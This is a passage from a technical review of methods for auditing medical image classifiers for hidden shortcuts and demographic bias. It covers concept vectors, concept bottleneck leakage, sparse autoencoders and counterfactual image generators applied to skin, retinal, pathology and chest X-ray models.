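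In the next check, one feature was negatively associated with the positive label in the training images but positively associated with it in the audit images. VCR correctly gave this feature a negative direction in 92% of 60 trials, while correlating OpenCLIP's labels with the model's outputs did so in 18%. A hospital that audits a purchased model on its own patients could face the same problem, because proxies may relate to disease differently in those patients than in the training data. When the training and audit images were alike, the simple correlation did slightly better than VCR.

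#### How examples in the prompt changed the skin-tone gap

The dermatology experiments started from a finding that adding solved examples to the prompt made OpenAI's GPT-4o better at judging whether lesions on dark skin were malignant, but worse at judging lesions on light skin. Without the examples, it did about equally well on both. Janizek and colleagues found a similar pattern in OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, a model whose gradients they could examine, when they tested it on Diverse Dermatology Images, a Stanford collection of skin photographs.

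They ran VCR separately for light and dark skin, with and without examples in the prompt. In every setting except light skin with examples, "tattoo", "purpura/petechiae" (spots of bleeding under the skin) or both significantly raised the predicted probability of malignancy. The photographs that best matched these concepts mostly showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy, rather than tattoos or bleeding.

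To check this, the researchers generated pictures of healthy skin and added four purple dots to each. The dots affected the malignancy score for dark skin with or without examples in the prompt, but for light skin only when the prompt had no examples, as VCR had predicted.

The experiment does not show that ink caused the skin-tone gap, because the generated pictures contained no lesions and the researchers did not remove ink from the real photographs to see whether the gap changed. Purple dots also stand out differently against light and dark skin. OpenFlamingo dates from 2023, so the result shows what the method can find rather than how current models behave.

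OpenFlamingo-4B also gave lower malignancy scores to skin on a face or scalp than to plain skin. The researchers first found signs of this using VCR with the concepts "neck" and "hair", then confirmed it with generated pictures of light skin only.

#### From skin to X-rays

Doctors' actions leave traces on skin photographs, as they do on radiology and pathology images, and a model may use these traces instead of signs of the disease. People can see and name the ink, hair and skin tone in a skin photograph, but nobody can see what in an X-ray indicates the patient's race, so an auditor's list of concepts may not include it.

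Janizek and colleagues also tried VCR on 400 CheXpert X-rays, half normal and half abnormal. One of the concepts that most strongly moved OpenFlamingo-4B towards "abnormal" was "wiring", which matched X-rays with pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. The researchers call this an obvious shortcut but did not confirm it by adding or removing wires. OpenFlamingo is not a diagnostic product, and the experiment did not compare demographic groups.

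### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model builds the named concepts into the diagnosis. One network predicts the concepts from the image, and a second, usually simple, model makes the diagnosis from those predictions alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ).

A concept bottleneck model bases its prediction on named concepts, such as "enlarged heart" and "fluid", so a doctor can see how much each contributed. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) uses 11 such concepts. These models usually need detailed labels, which *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* lists as one of their main difficulties. MONET's developers used automatic labels instead. Their model predicted malignancy with an AUC of 0.805 from 11 concepts chosen by dermatologists, and 0.854 from a standard list of 48.

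Concept scores can reveal a patient's race or sex even when neither is on the list of concepts, a problem called leakage. Suppose the network gives men with enlarged hearts a score of 0.92 for that concept and women with equally enlarged hearts 0.88. Both scores correctly indicate an enlarged heart, but the difference between them also reveals the patient's sex. If the disease is more common in men in the training data, the second model can use that difference when predicting the disease. Small differences in several concepts can reveal more than a difference in one, so a longer list can allow more leakage.

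In general, leakage of attribute a occurs when the predicted concepts ĉ reveal it even among patients with the same true concepts c:

p(a | ĉ, c) ≠ p(a | c).

An auditor can test whether concept scores carry demographic information beyond the concepts themselves by fitting a probe to predict demographics from the scores of patients whose true concepts are the same. Another check is to replace each score with a yes or no, retrain the model that classifies patients from the scores, and measure how much accuracy it loses. Some of that loss may come from discarding severity, because a score of 0.95 can mean a more severe finding than 0.70. For the same reason, the probe should compare patients with the same graded labels where those exist.

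The 2026 chest X-ray study checked its explanations by counting how many of the concepts truly present were among the model's top-ranked ones. A model can score well on this measure and still leak information through small differences in the concept scores, which the measure ignores. Yes-or-no concepts do not fully solve the problem, because a concept such as "support device" is itself a proxy for group membership if devices are more common in one group.

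### Mislabelled concepts

A wrong concept name can mislead an auditor. VCR labelled the ink marks "purpura", so an auditor who read only the ranked list would have concluded that the model relied on bleeding under the skin, which sounds medically sensible. Janizek and colleagues avoided this mistake by looking at the images that matched each concept most and least. Doing the same with X-rays takes a radiologist, and it may not work at all for a faint difference in contrast.

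Labels can also fail because a concept is rare. Rahman and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise a blue-white veil, a sign of melanoma, by having it distinguish the quarter of images with the highest predicted veil scores from the quarter with the lowest. But only 41 of 33,126 images scored at least 0.5, so the two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil, compared with 1.22 in blood vessels.

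TCAV nevertheless indicated that the classifier used the veil. Its concept examples came from the same faulty labels as the classifier's training data, so the concept and the classifier matched even though neither detected the veil. An auditor who takes both disease and concept labels from the same radiology reports runs a similar risk.

A second, independent set of labels helps expose such errors. When Rahman and colleagues checked their matched pairs with another labelling model, some of the other structures differed by up to 0.90 standard deviations. For a demographic audit, experts should label a sample of images from each patient group. If the software misses pacemakers more often in women, the "pacemaker" examples will contain too many images of men, and the concept vector will partly represent sex. MONET's developers found similar labelling accuracy across skin tones, but each new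 set of concepts and images needs its own check.

### Correlated concepts

Correct labels can still give a misleading vector if two concepts occur together. Suppose a pacemaker shifts the features by δ, being male shifts them by γ, and the concept vector points along the difference between the two sets' averages. If 70% of the pacemaker images and 50% of the random images show men, that difference is

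δ + (0.7 − 0.5)γ = δ + 0.2γ.

Suppose the prediction layer ignores pacemakers (w · δ = 0) but uses sex (w · γ = 2). Moving along the "pacemaker" direction raises the score by 0.4, so the TCAV score is 1. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses pacemakers, when it actually uses sex. Choosing sets with equal shares of men removes the γ term.

Comparing concept vectors from different hospitals can reveal this problem. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) built vectors for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, from the features of networks trained to reconstruct chest X-rays. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.10 between vectors from the NIH collection and vectors from CheXpert. Averaging several vectors for each collection raised the similarity to 0.41.

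They take this as evidence of stability, and the averaged vectors were far more alike than random ones. But averaged vectors from the same collection had a similarity of about 0.97, so chance probably explains little of the remaining difference between collections. The two "atelectasis" vectors may also represent features that often accompany the condition in each collection, such as tubes or a particular view.

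Auditors can also compare the vectors of different concepts. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that drafts radiology reports, measures the similarity between every pair of its concept vectors before testing whether the model uses them. If the vectors for "portable X-ray" and "Black patient" point in similar directions, an auditor can't interpret either concept's result on its own. The auditor should match each concept's image sets on the other concept, refit both vectors and see which effect remains.

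It is unclear how much correlation between features a concept test can tolerate. In Janizek and colleagues' 92% result, VCR usually found the correct sign of the effect even though the two features correlated at 0.6 in the audit images. But those features were simple shapes and colours, and a method can give the correct sign but the wrong size. The derivative measures a real effect inside the network, but whether the direction matches its name depends on the images the auditor used to define it. The surest check is to change only the concept in the image, for example by adding a pacemaker.

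### Missing concepts

A concept test cannot find a property that is missing from its list, and even a list of 20,000 words has gaps. VCR, for example, failed to detect position, so it might well have missed that the COVID-19 detectors described earlier responded to how high the shoulders appeared in the picture. Saliency maps are better suited to such cues. For properties without a name, auditors can use sparse autoencoders, which extract candidate concepts from the model's own features.

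An auditor can also estimate how much of an attribute's effect the named concepts explain. Let vₐ be the race direction and v₁ to v_K the directions for view, devices and other suspects. A regression splits vₐ into a weighted sum of these directions and a remainder r. The effect on a linear prediction layer then splits in the same way:

w · vₐ = Σₖ cₖ (w · vₖ) + w · r,

where cₖ is the weight of concept k. If the total is 1.0, with 0.3 from view and 0.2 from devices, the remaining 0.5 comes from something the auditor has not named.

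This calculation works only with a short list of concepts. A network with 1,024 features has at most 1,024 independent directions, so a few thousand concept vectors could reproduce any direction exactly, even if the concepts had nothing to do with race. The auditor should therefore repeat the calculation with the same number of random directions and count only how much more the named concepts explain.

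The concepts an auditor names can leave much of a classifier's behaviour unexplained, even in a well-studied task. Rahman and colleagues used seven standard skin structures and average colour to explain how melanoma scores changed across sets of altered images. These features accounted for only 10% to 29% of the variation.

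## Finding concepts with sparse autoencoders

An auditor can use a sparse autoencoder to look for shortcuts that nobody thought to list, because the autoencoder extracts concepts first and experts name them afterwards. Researchers have used the method to find cell types, ink and tissue folds in pathology models, and age-related features in models for retinal photographs. Nobody appears to have used it to find a racial or socioeconomic shortcut in a medical image classifier.

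### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single feature in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things, so inspecting features one at a time reveals little. A model with 1,000 features may represent far more than 1,000 properties by using a different combination of features for each property. Researchers look for these combinations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the model's features alone, without labels for disease or race.

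Its encoder turns the features h into a longer list of units u:

u = ReLU(W_e(h − b_d) + b_e).

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the features from the units:

ĥ = W_d u + b_d.

Training adjusts the matrices W_e and W_d and the constants b_e and b_d to minimise

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ |uⱼ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on active units, scaled by λ. Suppose activating a unit at 0.5 would reduce the squared error by 0.1. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.05 and the unit is worth using, but if λ is 0.3, the penalty is 0.15 and the unit stays off. The penalty therefore leaves only a few units active for each image. "Top-k" versions drop the penalty and keep only the k most active units.

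Each column of W_d is the direction in which one hidden unit moves the features. It works like the concept vectors in the previous section, but defining it doesn't require collecting examples of a concept.

The loss favours units that explain a lot of variation in the features, so the autoencoder may leave out a faint demographic signal. Suppose a model has 1,000 independent features, each with a variance of 1 within each of two equally sized racial groups, and the group means differ by 2 units along a single direction. That difference would predict race with an AUC of 0.92 but account for only about 0.1% of the total variance. An autoencoder that explained 94% of the variance could miss it.

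In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) recovered up to 87.8% of foundation models' performance on downstream tasks from only ten units, but good performance on those tasks does not rule out a race signal in what the units leave out. An auditor can check by training one probe to predict race from the original features and another to predict it from the features reconstructed from the units. If the second probe's AUC is much lower than the first's, the units have lost much of the race signal.

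### How experts label the units

To label a unit, researchers usually collect the images or patches that activate it most and ask an expert what they have in common. In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, 2026), two pathologists did this for an autoencoder trained on 11,603 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas. The autoencoder had 40,960 units, of which 30 could be active for any patch. Some sets of patches had an obvious theme, such as dense lymphocytes (a type of immune cell), but others did not, because a patch of tissue contains many things at once. For these, the researchers generated images in which one unit's activity gradually increased, so the pathologists could see what changed.

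Experts often agree that a unit represents a single concept. In the blinded study accompanying *Histoscope*, a tool for inspecting such units, pathologists judged that 82% of the sets of colorectal patches they saw showed one concept. But that concept may not be medically relevant.

Sharma asked an ophthalmologist to review 19 units from the retinal model RETFound, chosen because they best predicted one of four eye diseases or old age. The ophthalmologist saw the six images that activated each unit most, without knowing why the unit had been chosen, and judged 13 units clinically meaningful. Four of the other six responded to the image border or to image quality. One that responded to the border also predicted short-sightedness well, which makes it a good candidate for a shortcut.

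Another rejected unit predicted cataract and responded to haze in the lens. A cataract is a clouding of the lens, so the haze may be a legitimate sign of the disease. An auditor should therefore consult more than one expert, and ask each what a unit responds to before asking whether it is medically relevant.

### Cell types and artefacts in pathology models

Le, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability analysis on a pathology foundation model reveals biologically relevant embeddings*, trained an autoencoder with 3,072 units on a pathology model's features from 1.1 million tissue patches. One unit's activity correlated with the number of plasma cells, a type of immune cell, at 0.70, compared with 0.29 for the best of the model's original features. A later version, *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model*, reports that a model trained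 on everyday photographs had no such units for cell types.

The comparison with single features shows that the autoencoder gathered scattered information into one unit, but not that it detects plasma cells better than a probe, which can also combine many features. For an auditor, the more useful finding may be that other units responded to ink, blur and tissue folds, even though nobody had labelled these artefacts for the autoencoder. Any of them could act as a demographic proxy, but Le and colleagues did not test whether any unit's activity differed between demographic groups.

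Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues used their units to audit a classifier that detects breast cancer in lymph nodes. They ranked the units by contribution to the prediction and switched off the top five, which changed the result from "tumour" to "normal" in more than 80% of 1,000 images. The top unit responded to large tumour cells, as a pathologist would hope.

They then planted a shortcut by training a tumour classifier on images in which folds appeared mostly in normal tissue. The classifier detected 99.0% of tumours in similar images, but only 61.2% when the folds appeared in tumour tissue instead. Switching off five units that represented folds raised detection to 95.0% without retraining. This is good evidence that switching off units can remove a shortcut that is visible to people and has its own units. It does not test whether the method can discover an unknown shortcut, because the researchers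 already knew about the folds.

### Removing the scanner's traces

Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, tried to remove a less visible signal, the part of the site signature that a scanner leaves on a slide. All of the tissue came from their own prostate cancer collection, so the study tests differences in scanning and slide preparation, not between medical centres.

The researchers had 8,141 tissue samples that had each gone through two scanners. They trained an autoencoder to turn a pathology model's 768 features into 3,840 units, then trained a linear classifier to predict the scanner from the units. They set the units that pointed most strongly to the second scanner to zero. Finally, they trained a classifier on images from the first scanner to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. The AUCs for relapse were:

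| Test images | Original features | All units | 256 units removed | 3,500 units removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scanner | 0.682 | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.692 |
| Second scanner | 0.686 | 0.694 | 0.698 | 0.691 |
| Different part of the prostate | 0.654 | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.677 |
| Thinner slices | 0.605 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.586 |
| Thicker slices | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.596 |
| Longer staining | 0.617 | 0.618 | 0.620 | 0.627 |

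Averaged over the two scanners, the AUC rose from 0.684 to 0.696 with 256 units removed, but most of that gain came from using the autoencoder rather than from removing units. Averaged over the other four sets, it rose from 0.614 to 0.622 with 3,500 units removed. The researchers tried 13 numbers of units, and 3,500 did best on these same images, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

Witte and colleagues conclude that removing scanner-related units makes predictions more robust, but the table supports this only weakly. With the original features, the relapse classifier already did as well on the second scanner as on the first, so there was little dependence on the scanner to remove. The largest gain, from 0.654 to 0.677, was on tissue from a different part of the prostate, where the scanner and staining had not changed. The classifier may have improved because having only 340 units left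 made it less prone to overfitting. Removing 3,500 random units would test this, but the paper reports a random control only for a different measure.

That measure shows whether an image's 20 nearest neighbours in the feature space share its relapse outcome more than they share its scanner or preparation. It rose steadily as the researchers removed scanner-related units, but changed little when they removed up to about 1,000 random ones. The units therefore separate some of the information about the scanner from information about the cancer, although the effect on predictions is unclear.

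### Units that respond to both disease and age

Sharma used autoencoders to examine how three models represent glaucoma and age. The models were RETFound, DINOv2, and Dual-IFM, a retinal model designed to be interpretable. Each autoencoder had 8,192 units, of which 48 could be active for any patch of an image. For each model, Sharma listed the 20 units that best predicted glaucoma and counted how many were also among the 20 that best predicted being 60 or over, then did the same for sex:

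| Model | Units never active | Shared with age (by chance) | Shared with sex (by chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETFound | 27% | 7 (0.3) | 2 (0.3) |
| DINOv2 | 7% | 2 (0.1) | 2 (0.1) |
| Dual-IFM | 40% | 6 (0.2) | 1 (0.2) |

The numbers in brackets are averages over 1,000 random reassignments of the patients' ages and sexes. This is a stricter comparison than drawing two lists of 20 at random from 8,192 units, which would share only 0.05 units on average. Some units never activate, so an auditor has fewer candidate concepts to examine than the total number of units suggests.

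The overlap with age is far above chance, but it does not show that a diagnosis relies on age. Glaucoma patients are older on average, so a unit that detects only ageing can partly predict glaucoma. The chance figures do not account for this, because reassigning ages at random also breaks the link between age and glaucoma. A unit can also respond to both age and glaucoma without the diagnostic classifier giving it any weight. In the matched erasure test, Sharma found no detectable overlap between glaucoma and ageing in these models, although that test can miss a small one. Recalculating how well each unit predicts glaucoma among patients of the same age and sex would show which units detect more than ageing.

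The clearest sign of a shortcut came from applying RETFound's autoencoder to PAPILA, where healthy patients are younger than those with glaucoma. The unit that best predicted age in the original collection was also one of the best predictors of glaucoma in PAPILA. This fits the age shortcut that the erasure test found there, and is probably the closest anyone has come to seeing a demographic shortcut in single units of a medical image model. But Sharma found the unit by comparing it with recorded ages, so the autoencoder did not reveal an attribute nobody had thought to test.

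### Known targets and unknown ones

Researchers disagree about how useful sparse autoencoders are. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, summarise two large evaluations of sparse autoencoders on language models, both with disappointing results. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers trained on an autoencoder's units did no better than classifiers trained on the original features across 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Wu and colleagues found that four simpler methods were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting 500 chosen concepts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in response.

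Sharma found similar results for images. Dropping every unit that correlated with age or sex barely reduced the AUC of a probe that predicted sex from RETFound's features, from 0.559 to 0.551, but it lowered the AUC for macular degeneration, an eye disease, from 0.823 to 0.762. Erasing the age and sex directions from the original features lowered the disease AUC less.

Peng and colleagues argue that these failures all involve concepts the researcher had already chosen, and that autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts nobody has specified. Their main example is a study of what makes people click on news headlines. An autoencoder's units led to more statistically significant explanations than other methods did, and human raters found them more helpful.

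Both findings can be true because detecting a known concept and discovering an unnamed one are different tasks. When an auditor has labels for a concept, a probe can be trained to predict them from the features. The autoencoder is trained without those labels and loses some information when it reconstructs the features, so it is at a disadvantage. When nobody has named the concept, there are no labels to train a probe on, and a list of candidates is valuable even if some are wrong, because the auditor can check each one directly and discard the bad ones.

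An audit for race involves both tasks. The patient's race is on record, so a probe is the better tool for measuring whether a model encodes it. The image properties that carry the signal are unknown, and an autoencoder might help find them. However, the successes Peng and colleagues describe come mostly from text, where people can read the examples and say what they share. Radiologists may be unable to see what a group of X-rays has in common.

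The nearest work on race concerns text as well: Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, found units linked to Black patients in language models that read clinical notes. For an image classifier with a linear prediction layer, an auditor could begin by splitting the average difference in score between two racial groups into contributions from each unit:

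w · (μ₁ − μ₀) = Σⱼ (ūⱼ₁ − ūⱼ₀)(w · dⱼ) + w · (r₁ − r₀).

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the groups' average features, ūⱼ₁ and ūⱼ₀ are unit j's average activities in the two groups, dⱼ is the unit's direction, and r₁ and r₀ are the average parts of the features that the autoencoder does not reconstruct. If a unit's average activity is 0.8 in one group and 0.3 in the other, and w · dⱼ is 0.4, the unit adds 0.2 to the difference in log odds.

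The auditor would restrict the comparison to patients without the disease who are similar in age and sex. Radiologists would then label the units that contribute most, without knowing why the auditor chose them. If most of the difference came from the last term, the autoencoder would have missed the signal, so labelling more units would not help.

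## Altering images to see what changes the prediction

Comparing two versions of the same image is easier than working out what a group of different images shares. Researchers have used such pairs to show that a network predicting race from X-rays responds to the bones, the upper lungs and the position of the collarbones, and that skin cancer classifiers respond to the tint of a photograph. Since 2025, several groups have changed the patient's apparent race, sex or age in a chest X-ray and checked whether the diagnosis changes. This test can mislead if the image generator also alters signs of disease.

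### What the generator must do

An auditor can swap a text marker between two X-rays by hand, as in the COVID-19 study above, but a signal that nobody can see needs a generator, a network trained to produce an altered image x′ from an original x. If f is the classifier and t is the score the auditor wants, training minimises

L = λ₁ · |f(x′) − t| + λ₂ · d(x, x′) + λ₃ · R(x′).

The first term moves the score to its target. In the second, d measures how different the two images are. Without this term, the generator could substitute a different patient's image. In the third, R measures how unrealistic the altered image looks, and is usually computed by another network trained to tell real images from generated ones. Without this term, the generator could add faint noise that people can't see but that changes the classifier's score. The λs set the weight of each term.

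*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that an audit doesn't need clinically plausible images, because its purpose is to understand the classifier, not the disease. That is reasonable if the auditor only wants to know what is enough to change a decision. In a demographic audit, though, an unnatural image can change the score only because it is unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

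### Bones, lungs and collarbones in race prediction

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to eight prediction tasks on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and photographs of the outside of the eye. They trained their generator, StylEx, to rebuild each image so that it looked the same and got the same score from the classifier. This pushes the generator to represent whatever the classifier responds to.

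StylEx has thousands of internal settings, each of which changes some aspect of the image. The researchers turned each setting up and down on 1,000 images and kept those that often moved the classifier's output by more than 0.15, which left about ten per classifier. An expert chose the clearest of these for a panel of clinicians, social scientists and engineers. The clinicians first described what had changed in the images, and the whole panel then discussed why it might help the classifier.

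One classifier distinguished Black patients from others in chest X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess, with an AUC of 0.961. The panel discussed three changes that affected it:

- **More conspicuous bones** raised the predicted probability that the patient was Black. Denser bones stand out more, but the panel would not attribute a difference in density to biology, because nutrition or environmental exposure could also produce it.
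- **Larger upper lungs** lowered the probability. They can be a sign of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some studies find this disease less common in Black people, while others find that doctors screen Black people for it less often.
- **Higher collarbones** also lowered the probability. Collarbones tend to appear higher on portable X-rays taken from the front. The panel had expected more of these among Black patients, who are hospitalised more often, but in this dataset they made up 76% of White patients' X-rays and 69% of Black patients'.

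The collarbone effect is therefore in the direction expected from the data. But view alone would separate Black from White patients with an AUC of only 0.535, by the formula for yes-or-no features given earlier. Bone cannot fully explain the signal either, because clipping the brightest parts of the images barely reduced the networks' performance in the 2022 race study. The panel also saw only changes that an expert had found clear, and experts could not describe some of the others. The three changes are plausibly part of the race signal, but how much of it they explain is unknown.

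The clearest demographic proxy was eyeliner in the eye photographs. A classifier for low haemoglobin, which is common in women of reproductive age, gave higher scores when the generator thickened the eyeliner. Lang and colleagues had trained the same network to predict sex, and thicker eyeliner also raised the predicted probability that the patient was female. The panel concluded that the classifier had probably picked up a confounder.

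Another change, a pale ring around the cornea, lowered the predicted probability of poorly controlled diabetes, even though such rings become more common and blood sugar tends to rise with age. The way care is organised may explain this. The photographs came from a Los Angeles screening programme that mainly serves uninsured and low-income patients. It refers those with the most serious eye disease elsewhere, so the older patients who remain may be unusually healthy.

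### How dermatologists coded the changes

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless look-alikes, including two from smartphone apps. Their study, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, later appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

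The researchers adapted an existing generator that could make irrelevant changes. Its realism test compared an altered image only with real images that the classifier scored similarly, so a "malignant" version could gain any feature common in those images, whether or not the classifier used it. The researchers removed this incentive by comparing altered images with all real images. They also reduced the weight on similarity from the recommended 100 to 3 so that people could see the differences.

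For each original, the generator made one version that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. The researchers kept 192 originals whose altered versions crossed the decision threshold for every classifier and had no obvious artefacts. Of these, 100 were taken through a skin magnifier and 92 were ordinary photographs. Two dermatologists judged which version in each pair looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words, without knowing which classifier was involved or how it had classified each version. After each dermatologist had assessed 100 pairs, the researchers made a list of the common descriptions, which the dermatologists could still add to.

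Many of the changes were clinically sound. Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier, and it nearly always made the prediction more malignant, as it would a dermatologist's. The classifiers also responded to the number of colours in a lesion, and some responded to irregular pigment networks or a blue-white veil.

Other changes had doubtful or no medical relevance, including hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and a pink tint over the whole image. The same change could raise one classifier's score and lower another's. To check the effect of the tint, the researchers shifted the colour of 20,260 images directly, without using the generator. Pinker images got lower malignancy scores from one classifier, DeepDerm, and higher ones from another, Scanoma, as the coded pairs had suggested. This is good evidence that the tint affected the scores. Most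 other changes have no such direct edit, and the counts record how often the dermatologists noticed a change, not how far it moved the score.

Darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference in the ordinary photographs and was consistently associated with a malignant prediction. It was most prominent for a classifier trained only on light skin. The classifiers may be responding directly to skin tone, but the generator may have changed skin tone and lighting together, and comparing the image pairs cannot separate the two effects. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues point out that sensitivity to lighting could also disadvantage patients with dark skin, because cameras are often designed to favour accurate colour in light skin.

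### Altering whole tissue slides

Generators for tissue images have usually altered one small tile at a time, whereas a slide classifier combines thousands. Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026), in *SCALE*, extended the method to whole slides in four steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder with 12,288 units, trained on 141 million tiles, supplies candidate tissue patterns. The method picks the unit whose activity is most characteristic of the target class, such as "tumour", compared with the original class.

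2. It averages the autoencoder's codes for the ten tiles that activate this unit most, which gives a prototype p. It then moves the code z of each tile to be edited towards the prototype:

   z′ = (1 − s)z + sp,

   where s is between 0 and 1 and was usually 0.9.

3. It blends the result into the tile's original features, and an image generator draws new tissue from them. Editing starts with the tiles to which the classifier gives most weight and proceeds through overlapping windows, so that new tissue joins smoothly to old.

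4. The classifier scores the altered slide.

The researchers tested nine kinds of change on 134 slides, including changes from normal tissue to tumour and between positive and negative for human papillomavirus (HPV). Editing about 6% of the tiles in normal colon slides raised the predicted probability of a tumour to nearly 1. Changing the prediction for a head and neck cancer from HPV-negative to HPV-positive took many more edits. The predicted probability of HPV passed 0.5 only after half the tiles had changed, and it reached about 0.7 when all of them had.

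Six pathologists then reviewed 30 cases, with two pathologists assessing each case, without knowing which method had produced each image. They rated SCALE's image more plausible than those from two simpler versions of the method in 55 of 60 assessments, and closer to the target class than the original image in 58. These results show that SCALE improves on the simpler versions and makes recognisable changes, but not that pathologists would mistake its images for real tissue.

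None of the tasks involved race, sex or age. In a demographic audit, editing towards the prototype could also make a tile's stain look more like one hospital's, because the prototype averages the complete codes of only ten tiles and most of them might come from that hospital. Qin and colleagues report that colour normalisation made no meaningful difference to their results, but normalisation leaves much of the site signature in place. An auditor could run a hospital classifier on the tiles before and after editing to see whether the predicted hospital changes.

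### Changing race, sex or age in a chest X-ray

An auditor can also alter the demographic attribute and watch the diagnosis, instead of pushing the diagnosis and watching what changes. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, did this for self-reported race. Their system turns an X-ray into a code z, removes as much information about race from z as it can, and then generates Asian, Black and White versions of the image. A classifier passes if

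E[ŷ | do(A = a), z] = E[ŷ | do(A = a′), z]

for every pair of races a and a′. Here ŷ is the diagnosis, and "do" means that the auditor sets the race label and leaves z alone. A statistical test on the matched images decides whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

The researchers tested 100 classifiers on each of two collections. On CheXpert, the test flagged 96.3% of the strongly biased classifiers and 15.3% of the least biased ones. On MIMIC-CXR, it flagged 95.7% and 14.7%. If race had no effect on the least biased classifiers, the test should have flagged only about 5% of them. The researchers also used the same system's codes to decide how biased each classifier was, so the detection rates are not fully independent of that system. On artificial data, where the right answer was known, the test flagged 96.1% of biased models and 22.0% of nearly unbiased ones.

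Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, altered sex and age in X-rays scored by an effusion classifier. They made 16 versions of each image, combining two sexes with eight ages, and calculated the flip rate:

flip rate = average over patients and versions of 1[decision on x ≠ decision on x′],

where the bracket counts 1 if the decision changes and 0 if it does not.

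The researchers trained a classifier with a known sex bias by removing 95% of the sick men and healthy women from its training data. On a balanced CheXpert test set, its average prediction error (cross-entropy) was 0.443, almost the same as an ordinary classifier's 0.444. The altered images revealed the bias, with an error of 0.699 for the biased classifier and 0.594 for the ordinary one.

The flip rate distinguished the ordinary classifier from the biased one less well. When the researchers tested the CheXpert classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, the rate was 14.3% for the ordinary classifier and 15.8% for the biased one. Half of the 16 versions keep the patient's own sex, which dilutes the effect of a sex bias, so an auditor should calculate the rate separately for each attribute. The ordinary classifier's rate may be high because it also relies on sex or age, or because the generator changes the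 fluid around the lungs, so a flip rate of 14% is hard to interpret without a comparison.

### When the generator changes more than the attribute

A generator learns which features tend to occur together in its training data. If Black patients in the data have fewer effusions or more X-rays from one machine, altering an image to look like a Black patient's may also remove some fluid or add traces of that machine. Body build can change in the same way. The auditor may then attribute a change in score to race when one of these other changes caused it.

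Suppose a classifier does not use race, and visible fluid adds 4 to its log odds of effusion. If changing the label from White to Black makes fluid 11 percentage points less common in the generated images, matching the difference in the MIMIC-CXR training data, the average log odds fall by 0.44. That would lower a score of 50% to 39%, and someone using the test would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on race.

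Removing race from the code, as Ma and colleagues do, does not solve this problem and may make it worse. Where effusion rates differ between racial groups, knowing whether a patient has an effusion reveals a little about race. A code with no information about race therefore cannot record effusion perfectly, and the generator may use the race label to supply the missing information. In both collections, every effusion classifier scored in the more biased range. This leakage could produce that result, but so could real reliance on race.

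Leakage can also change the scores for diseases the edit did not alter. *RoentMod* (2025) used altered X-rays to show that common chest X-ray models treat one disease as evidence of others, so sicker patients get higher scores overall. If an edit meant to change the patient's race accidentally enlarges the heart, the pneumonia score may rise as well.

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, use a standard set of checks for their generator, RadCF, which can change sex, age, view and effusion:

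1. Rebuild the image without changing any attribute. The result should match the original, and any shift in the diagnostic score is an error that the auditor should allow for in later comparisons.

2. Change the attribute and then change it back. The image should return to its starting point.

3. Use separate classifiers to confirm that the chosen attribute changed and the others did not.

4. Compare the altered images with real ones for realism.

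The third check is the most direct test for leakage. The table shows its results when four generators changed the X-ray's view:

| Generator | View changed as requested | Effusion status preserved | Sex preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 97.6% | 70.6% | 73.4% |
| Diffusion model | 95.7% | 75.9% | 95.3% |
| Image-space flow | 98.4% | 76.2% | 93.1% |
| RadCF | 99.6% | 72.6% | 94.8% |

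RadCF was the best at changing the view but worse than two of the others at preserving effusion. Effusion classifiers also make mistakes on unaltered X-rays, so a generator should be judged only by how far accuracy falls below its level on those X-rays. The hierarchical autoencoder's low figure for sex is harder to attribute to classifier error, because the sex classifier did much better on images from the other three generators.

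Passing this check is not conclusive, because the separate classifiers may also use shortcuts. If an effusion classifier relies on sex, its output could change when only the breast shadow has changed and the fluid has not. Radiologists who do not know which image is the original should therefore compare fluid, heart size and body width in a sample of pairs. This comparison is needed even when the altered images look real. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging*, experts could not tell altered retinal photographs from real ones, but a realistic image can still have the wrong features changed.

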